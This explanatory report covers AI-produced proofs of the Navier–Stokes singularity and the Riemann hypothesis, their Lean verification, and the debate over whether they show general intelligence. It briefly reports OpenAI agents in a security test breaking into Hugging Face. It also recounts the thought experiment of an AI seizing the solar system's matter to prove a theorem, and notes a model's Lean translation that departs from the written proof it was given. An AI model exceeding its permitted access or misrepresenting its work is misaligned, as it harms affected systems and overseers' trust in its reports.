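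OpenAI announced on September 8, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that a singularity can form. In its example, an outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow this if the force is smooth, so that the breakdown comes from the fluid.

Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account. On September 1, staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They launched agents running an unreleased internal model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, the system had a proof for Navier–Stokes. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. If all 10,000 ran throughout,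 they worked a combined 100 years or so.

While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Across all the problems they tried, they sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million. These estimates exclude the text the agents read, and OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the internal model, so it is unclear how much special training in mathematics the model had.

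### The parallel work of Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had been collaborating privately on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They were trying to complete a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

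As Tao (2026) explains, the method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, localised ripple. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. Once the ripple has grown large enough to dominate, it amplifies a still finer ripple in the same way, and so on until the velocity becomes infinite. An outside force makes up the difference between this constructed flow and what the fluid would do by itself. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make the method work only with a force that was not completely smooth.

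On August 15, Alpöge and Buckmaster got it to work with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster found the first AI-written proof horrendous to read, but it had passed Lean's checks by August 22. They spent the next two weeks trying to make it readable, and published it earlier than they wanted after learning about OpenAI's work. They held back another result, for a fluid with weaker viscosity than in the Navier–Stokes equations, because Lean had not finished checking it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarked that mathematicians were now using Lean as a time-stamp to claim theorems before writing them up properly.

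OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its publication, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. But it says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products helped to improve its models. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else was trying to solve the problem by adding a smooth force. OpenAI's staff told him that they had begun with the version without a force and had also given the model easier problems first, including the Euler equations.

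The system would therefore have needed more than 88 hours to solve the problem from scratch. People chose the problem and the easier versions to try first, and the rumour led them to believe that a solution was within reach. Willison compares this with computer security, where the rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

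OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two do not match. For example, one step in the written proof bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean code needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

They also gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model wrote a correct one instead. The Lean code was valid, but a reader who took it as confirmation of the written proof would have been misled.

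Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They argue that somebody still has to check the written proof separately. This matters because people who want to use the ideas will learn them from the written proof.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a singularity can form in the Navier–Stokes equations without outside force. They had heavy AI assistance, according to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). A computer built an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then showed that an exact solution lies close to it. They also proved the corresponding result for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu, and Lean has checked both proofs.

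### The release of October 6

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, one for each problem. It had given its model about 4,000 open problems from most areas of mathematics. In most cases, one agent worked from one prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), published by Paradigm 3, analyzed the release four days later.

The 372 problems are about 9% of the 4,000 OpenAI tried. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000. It counted another 27% of the 372 as solved in special cases. The solved problems include 90 from a list of 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

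Each result used an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. These figures cover only the successes. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

A search through cases can sometimes find a counterexample, as the SAT solver did with EFX, but only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs.

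Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements in the Lean code matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted in November that several AI results without Lean proofs had to be retracted, but none with Lean proofs did. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much help the model received on the others. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the model specially for mathematics.

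One of the strongest results was about the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians already knew that its nontrivial zeros have real parts between 0 and 1 and lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 and so, by symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8. This means the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For a number with about a hundred digits, this allows an error of up to about 10^87, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only about 10^50.

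The number theorist Frank Calegari called this a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. It has a Lean proof, but OpenAI did not obtain it by the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

Another paper dealt with equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model proved the same for solutions in fractions, in a 62-page argument that relies on two other new results in the release.

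### From Stepanov's argument to the Riemann hypothesis

In August, Claude had already proved that at least two-thirds of the zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, where the Riemann hypothesis places them all. Jarred Sumner at Anthropic had asked it to work on the hypothesis, which it did not prove. The paper names Claude (2026) as its author and credits Sumner with guiding the investigation. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the result, and the company reports that Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

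The proof that followed in November derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, one that André Weil had already proved in the 1940s. In this analogue, a typical equation in two unknowns is solved in a finite number system, such as the remainders after division by a prime *q*, and the number of solutions differs from *q* by at most a fixed multiple of √*q*.

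Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. In (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), for example, the zero at 1 counts twice, so its multiplicity is 2. A polynomial cannot have more zeros, counted with multiplicity, than its degree, so if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Higher multiplicity gives a sharper limit, and a multiplicity of about √*q* reduces the error to about √*q*.

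Mathematicians had long wanted to carry this over to ordinary primes, but multiplicity depends on derivatives. For example, the number 1 is a double zero of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) because both the polynomial and its derivative are zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nobody knew what should replace multiplicity.

### Six weeks of work

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's statement, which includes a timeline that Claude compiled. The timeline starts on October 6, the day of OpenAI's release. One of OpenAI's papers included an argument about Siegel zeros, which are possible exceptions to a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge recognised this argument as Stepanov's without the multiplicity.

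Alpöge also had a new and very short proof of the finite version of the hypothesis. It rests on an identity,

*qN* = *M*^*k* + *R*

where *M* is the sum whose size one wants to limit, *N* is a related sum over the solutions of one equation, and *R* is a remainder. If *N* and *M*^*k* have opposite signs, they cannot offset each other, so the size of *M*^*k* is at most the size of *R*. A good limit on the remainder is then enough, and nobody has to calculate *N*. By October 19 Alpöge and Claude were looking for a form of this identity that would work for ordinary primes.

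On October 20 they settled on the quantity to control:

*G*(*x*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*x*/*n* − 1) − *x* log *x* + (1 + *γ*)*x*

The sum runs over the whole numbers *n* up to *x*. Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a prime *p* or a power of *p*, and zero otherwise. The other terms subtract what the sum would be if the primes were spread as evenly as possible (*γ* is a constant, about 0.577). *G*(*x*) therefore measures how far the primes depart from that even spread.

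Alpöge and Claude found a replacement for multiplicity in automorphic forms, which are highly symmetrical functions that carry information about whole numbers. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another with a different kind of symmetry. They first found a construction that behaved like multiplicity 2, then saw that further lifts would increase the multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of about √*x* lifts, which matches the multiplicity of about √*q* in the finite case. Alpöge singled out this chain as the step that would most astonish other mathematicians.

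The timeline ends on November 16 with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which also covers the primes in regular sequences, such as those that end in 7. Alpöge released the proof four days later.

By this account, Alpöge set the overall direction, choosing to combine two ideas from the finite setting, looking for a suitable determinant by analogy with that setting, and steering Claude to the corresponding situation for ordinary primes. Claude then took the lead. It contributed dozens of steps that Alpöge describes as awe-inspiring, as well as technical expertise in a kind of automorphic form that Alpöge admits to knowing little about. They produced the Lean version together. Alpöge says some of the human choices may have made the argument longer than necessary.

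Tao says Alpöge used an internal model. Claude models are general, but Anthropic has not disclosed whether this one had extra training in mathematics or how much computation the proof took.

### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three stages.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving an upper bound on combinations of sums like *G*(*x*). The bound is a power of *x* whose exponent can be made as close to 1/2 as one likes. The proof establishes it only within certain long stretches, each running from some number *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), which occur arbitrarily far out. This stage uses the chains of theta lifts and a large part of modern number theory.

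The next stage rules out zeros to the right of the critical line. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing up and down by an amount that grows roughly like *x*^0.6. For some large enough *x*, an upward swing would exceed the upper bound, which is a contradiction. The sums in a combination all have positive weights, so their swings from the same zero cannot cancel out.

The zeros in the strip are symmetric about the line, so any zero to the left would have a mirror image to the right. The previous stage ruled out zeros to the right, so all the zeros in the strip must lie on the line.

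### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge thought it would be wrong to publish the ordinary written version of the proof, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The only proof released on November 20 was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). He asked whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than a similar one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The last question is serious because, as Aaronson notes, past bugs have allowed Lean to accept a proof that 0 = 1.

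The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the one in Mathlib exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the raw proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The communities declared full confidence in the result.

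*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker checked almost 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a shorter version that proves the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Six checkers accepted it.

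By contrast, Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis without using AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University published it on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. One expert had already been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its publication, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Results in computer science and optimisation

Quantum computers can solve some problems with far fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. In the known examples with exponential savings, the data has a special structure. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that such structure is necessary, and reduced the question to one about polynomials. They conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial takes many on-or-off inputs, always gives a value between 0 and 1, and varies noticeably, then at least one input must have a noticeable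 influence on its value. If so, an ordinary computer could look up the influential inputs first and predict the quantum computer's answer on most data.

The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November. Its research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof checker Lean verified it, and Aaronson wrote that experts had also read and understood it.

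The proof that VP differs from VNP is about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers have almost the same formula, except that the determinant subtracts half of the terms and the permanent adds them all. For a table with 100 rows, a computer can find the determinant in about a million steps, while the best general method for the permanent takes about 10^32. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent, and the 2026 proof confirms this.

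On November 24, OpenAI released two more results, on what Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, called the two big open problems in the field. One is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under simple limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its materials. Fast methods have existed since 1979, but the number of steps they need depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. OpenAI's algorithm removes that dependence.

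The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear programming problem form a many-sided shape, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The popular simplex method walks from corner to corner along the edges. The conjecture was that any two corners are joined by a fairly short route, with the number of edges limited by some fixed power of the number of sides. OpenAI's system proved that some shapes have corners with no such route between them, and Lean checked the proof. No way of choosing the route can therefore make the simplex method fast in every case, so the new algorithm must work differently.

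### Massed agents, single prompts and work with an expert

| Result | Model | What people did | Computation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | General | Supplied a collection of problems | Not public | Outside mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes | Internal, with undisclosed training | Chose the problem and easier versions to try first | 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours | Lean |
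| October release | Undisclosed | Supplied about 4,000 problems | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Lean for 42% |
| Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude model, with undisclosed training | Alpöge directed the search for about six weeks | Not public | Lean and several independent checkers |

The Navier–Stokes result took thousands of times as many tokens as a typical result in the October release. Single prompts suit someone with a long list of problems who does not mind which ones the model solves. They failed on about nine problems in ten, but each attempt cost so little that this did not matter. Someone who wants the answer to one particular problem needs more computing or more expert time.

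A swarm of agents can work quickly because it follows many approaches in parallel and shares what it learns, but it does not always succeed. OpenAI's September effort covered all the open Millennium Prize problems, which then included the Riemann hypothesis, and used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but one mathematician working with Claude had a proof two months later.

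This is some evidence that expert guidance was valuable, but the comparison is not fair. Alpöge had a different model and could start from the argument in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI may also have stopped its agents early. Measuring how much Alpöge added would require running the same model on the same problem with and without an expert, which nobody has done.

None of the three approaches worked in isolation. OpenAI's agents started because of a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were building on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge took a crucial hint from an OpenAI paper. The models had also learned from the published work of several generations of mathematicians.

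### Is a proof enough without understanding?

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They said that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

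Proving a hard theorem used to be a good proxy for understanding it, because people could seldom find a proof without learning why the theorem was true. They often had to invent concepts that were useful elsewhere. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean establishes that the hypothesis is true, but readers learn little from it about why the primes behave as they do. Strogatz (2026) argues in *Wimbledon, the U.S. Open, and the future of mathematics* that mathematics is more than its results, because it is also a human way of seeing and a conversation between generations.

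One reply is that the truth of a theorem is valuable in itself. Many number theory papers prove results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and all those results are now established. Readers can use them without understanding the proof of the hypothesis. Likewise, an algorithm works whether or not its users can follow the argument behind it.

A second reply is that understanding can come later, and some evidence supports this. In August, Alpöge and Buckmaster had a barely readable proof about the Euler equations, and by November they and Coiculescu had a readable one. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in only five days. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof.

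But a shorter Lean proof still doesn't explain the result. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI models. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long and relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and AI systems will meanwhile go on producing new proofs. This is the strongest case for the medallists' worry, because unexplained theorems could accumulate faster than anyone can work through them.

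Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians the kind of recognition for new and compelling "motivated explanations" that they have until now received for new proofs. A motivated explanation shows how someone could have arrived at an idea. This recognition would give people a reason to work on the backlog. AI systems might also help with this work, though explanations are much harder to score than proofs because Lean cannot check whether a reader has understood them.

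De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The comparison has limits because a proof, unlike a win at chess, usually raises new questions, and somebody has to decide which are worth asking.

How much the objection matters depends on why people wanted the solution. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm, or a cryptographer who needs to know whether a code is safe, can use a result that nobody fully understands. A mathematician who hoped the Riemann hypothesis would reveal something new about the primes has yet to get most of what they wanted.

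## Did those proofs require general intelligence?

Long before Alpöge's announcement, writers on AI had treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. They assumed that a system that could find such a proof could do almost anything else. The models of 2026 cast doubt on that assumption because they solve famous problems but still fail at a lot of ordinary paid work.

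### A warning named in advance

In a well-known thought experiment, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, exterminating humanity in the process. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests the idea may have come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Williams notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

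The story is a warning that an AI with a harmless goal may do terrible things to achieve it. It assumes that an AI set to work on the Riemann hypothesis would also be able to take over the solar system, but gives no argument that solving the problem requires general intelligence.

Others treated the proof itself as the warning. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reproduces a December 2024 post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, called solving the hypothesis a dangerous threshold. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in the same year that if AI proved it, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that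 the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize Problems.

In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas.

### The argument from breadth

Behind these expectations is an argument that people seldom spell out. It has three premises:

1. The great problems need new concepts, or new connections between fields.
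2. Finding these takes breadth across many fields.
3. A system with that much breadth will have general ability.

If all three are true, any system that solves a great problem will also be good at most other intellectual work.

The first premise is true of some famous problems and false of others. Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem by following Kempe's century-old plan with a computer, and EQP settled the Robbins conjecture by deriving one equation after another. The Navier–Stokes result built on a method that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. Sometimes a problem stays open because experts misjudged it. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object that AI found even though an influential 1996 paper had asserted that it could not exist.

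The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the second of Tao's two options, because it connects Stepanov's argument with automorphic forms. It is unclear whether it also contains a new type of mathematics. Williams says the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. It also relies on a large body of published results, and Rubinstein has compiled a census of them.

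AI systems have so far shown much less sign of inventing new fields. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that the company's Astra model was not creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Häggström (2026), *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a similar argument made after the Riemann proof by a fellow researcher, who says AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, which is a fair complaint if the aim is to belittle the proof. But asking great questions may well be a separate ability from answering them, and Brown had drawn that distinction three months before the proof.

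The second premise is well supported within mathematics. The unit distance conjecture was a problem in geometry, but the disproof came from algebraic number theory. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's remark that the Riemann proof contains "an astounding amount of mathematics", far more than Alpöge had expected as a student. Few people could know all of it well. Alpöge had spent years preparing for the problem and still needed Claude's expertise in one central area.

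However, this breadth is within mathematics, and nobody has pointed to a step that depended on knowing medicine or law. One system also does not have to supply all of it. Alpöge and Claude each contributed knowledge that the other lacked or had not thought to use.

The third premise is the weakest, although it is plausible for people. Human brains evolved without needing astrophysics or abstract algebra, yet they can do both, which suggests that the abilities behind different sciences come together. A long proof also takes planning, a memory for what has failed, and judgement about which ideas to abandon, all of which are useful in other work.

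But humans didn't evolve to do mathematics, whereas engineers can train a system on it directly. They may therefore get mathematical ability without the other abilities that accompany it in people. The abilities a person needs to solve a problem are a poor guide to those a machine needs. Good human chess players, for example, rely on planning, memory and judgement, but the network that AlphaZero trained for chess can do nothing else, and it beat Stockfish, a program that outplays every human.

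We can't tell from the models that produced the proofs whether the third premise is true, because they learned from text on every subject. They could have learned to write essays, for example, from the essays in that text rather than through their ability in mathematics.

### The forecasts that failed

Almost everyone who predicted a date for the proof expected it later than it came. The first row below comes from *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, which reposts an interview with the founders of Harmonic, and the other figures come from Williams, Mowshowitz and Häggström. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys them regularly.

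| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Harmonic's founders, 2024 | People and AI together prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao, about a month before the proof | A proof with AI's help around 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% chance that another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year |
| Metaculus, a week before the proof | A proof in 2035 |

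Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users do not update their predictions, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035. Claude's forecast was no better, putting the chance of success within a particular 40-day window at 0.05% and describing anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, had called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

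These misses show that forecasters underestimated how fast AI was improving at mathematics, overestimated how hard the problem was, or both. They are only weak evidence about what kind of AI the problem required. Someone might have thought in July that only AGI could prove the hypothesis, and that AGI was twenty years away. The proof shows that at least one of those beliefs was wrong, but not which. Tao, for example, was wrong about the date by 24 years, but seems to have been right that a proof would need a new connection between areas.

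Some people concluded that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström thinks this is mostly a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and quotes a reply by Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk. Soares agrees but adds that if even this hypothesis was easier than expected, much more efficient ways of building AI might also be easier to find than expected.

In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the structure of the finished proof. But he also sees a danger in this, since any problem can look easy once a model has solved it. A claim that only general AI could solve a certain problem would be untestable if its supporters could always say afterwards that the problem had not been hard enough.

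Forecasters can also overreact. Within a week of the proof, traders on one prediction market raised the implied chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction and thinks the old price was too low, but has no strong opinion on the new one. A method based on chains of theta lifts has no obvious use for P versus NP, so the proof should change estimates of AI's mathematical ability more than estimates of that problem's difficulty.

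### What people made of the proof

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That includes AI research, where a developer can measure whether a change makes a model better. He compares the announcement to a company reporting that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material isn't an immediate danger, but the same production line might eventually reach that level.

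Yudkowsky also makes a statistical argument. When AI solved earlier problems, sceptics could reasonably ask whether those problems just happened to suit it. In OpenAI's October release, for example, AI solved only about 9% of the problems it tried. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign years before AI solved it, so nobody chose it because of that success. This is a good reason to believe that the models' mathematical ability is real and broad, but it is not evidence about anything outside mathematics, because every problem on the list was mathematical.

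Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, but does not claim to know. If it doesn't, AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

The two views are compatible. An AI system could be excellent wherever a computer can check the result and mediocre elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2024), in *o3, Oh My*, predicted something like this when OpenAI announced o3, because models are easiest to train on tasks whose answers a machine can score. Mowshowitz also wrote that o3, with the right tools, might plan a perfectly good wedding. But a couple wants *their* wedding, and the hard part is finding out what they want and dealing with everyone involved, which no verifier can do.

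In the comments on that article, one reader suggested the name "narrow AGI" for a system that reaches human level in mathematics and coding but not in other work. The reader argued that it would be much easier to build than full AGI and might still lead to superintelligence, with the missing abilities added later. Such a system would not be AGI as most people define it, so if the reader is right, a society could reach superintelligence without building AGI first.

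Aaronson, writing after the Navier–Stokes result, thinks a rapid transformation by AI has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson no longer expects anyone to need a theorem from him, but still unloads the dishwasher. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult kind of thinking. Yates could be right even if AI remained poor at much easier things, because being able to do what humans find difficult is not the same as having general intelligence.

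Snider agrees that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but thinks the order of events is good for safety. AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the wider world. Snider attributes this order to luck, since companies were working on both. Claude also stayed on task for weeks, without talking Alpöge into choosing an easier problem or breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's proof. Snider concludes that people may be able to use such systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

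One commenter replied that this depends on how hard the safety problem is. The proof is excellent news if the problem is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. But if it is much harder or has no solution, AI could greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI while making little progress on controlling it. Another commenter asked what "broad real-world autonomy" means, and how research differs from it other than by not involving robots.

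Snider's argument is weak on the second question. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Agents that can do this already have considerable autonomy, at least on computers, so the gap between research ability and wider action is narrower than Snider suggests.

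### How the same models do at other work

If the third premise were true, models that prove great theorems should also do well at unrelated work. The evidence is strongest in fields close to mathematics.

One such field is cryptography. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who a message is from. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the work from about 3 × 10^38 steps to about 2 × 10^19. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. HAWK's designers withdrew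 it the next day, before anyone had put it into use.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first because the original code did not have the property. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, although it covered more than the new proofs do.

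Both results are useful outside mathematics but remain close to it. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions that number theorists have long studied. The other result is a mathematical proof about software. A computer can also check both results, so they support Yudkowsky's claim about testable tasks without contradicting Williams.

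The Remote Labor Index covers work that is further from mathematics. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's original instructions and files. People compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that pass. The index leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that must be done in person.

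The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of how uneven these abilities are. In 2024, one of the developers of the benchmark FrontierMath said its Tier 4 was meant to contain problems so hard that solving them would take the abilities of an entire top mathematics department. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. But it failed about four out of five freelance projects, most of which one competent professional could do alone.

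The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs did not require AGI, unless the unreleased models behind them are far better at ordinary work than the released ones. A system that matched capable humans across most intellectual work would not fail most of a set of routine freelance jobs. This conclusion applies only to AGI, because a model that scores 41.3% on such varied work is still far more general than AlphaProof.

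It is unclear how far the rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index supports the third premise. Models improved at freelance work and mathematics in the same year, but developers have also been training them to use computers, produce documents and complete long tasks. The scores don't measure how much of the improvement in freelance work came from mathematics.

### The experiment nobody has run

No one has run the decisive test, which would be to give the same open problems to a leading general model and to a model trained only on mathematics with equal computing power.

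One is a shortage of mathematical text. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek collected about 120 billion tokens of mathematics from the web to train a model called DeepSeekMath, and Meta trained its general model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. A model of the same size as Llama 3.1 would have to train on DeepSeek's collection about 125 times to use as much computing power on mathematics alone. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on fresh text, but that further repetition soon adds little. A developer could make up the difference with machine-generated proofs, as DeepMind did for AlphaProof, but AlphaProof's practice problems came from a general model.

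It is also hard to say what counts as mathematics alone, because mathematicians write in ordinary language, borrow examples from physics and use computer code. A model trained without any of these would be at a disadvantage unrelated to generality in the usual sense. If it failed, researchers would not know whether it lacked breadth, data or just fluent English.

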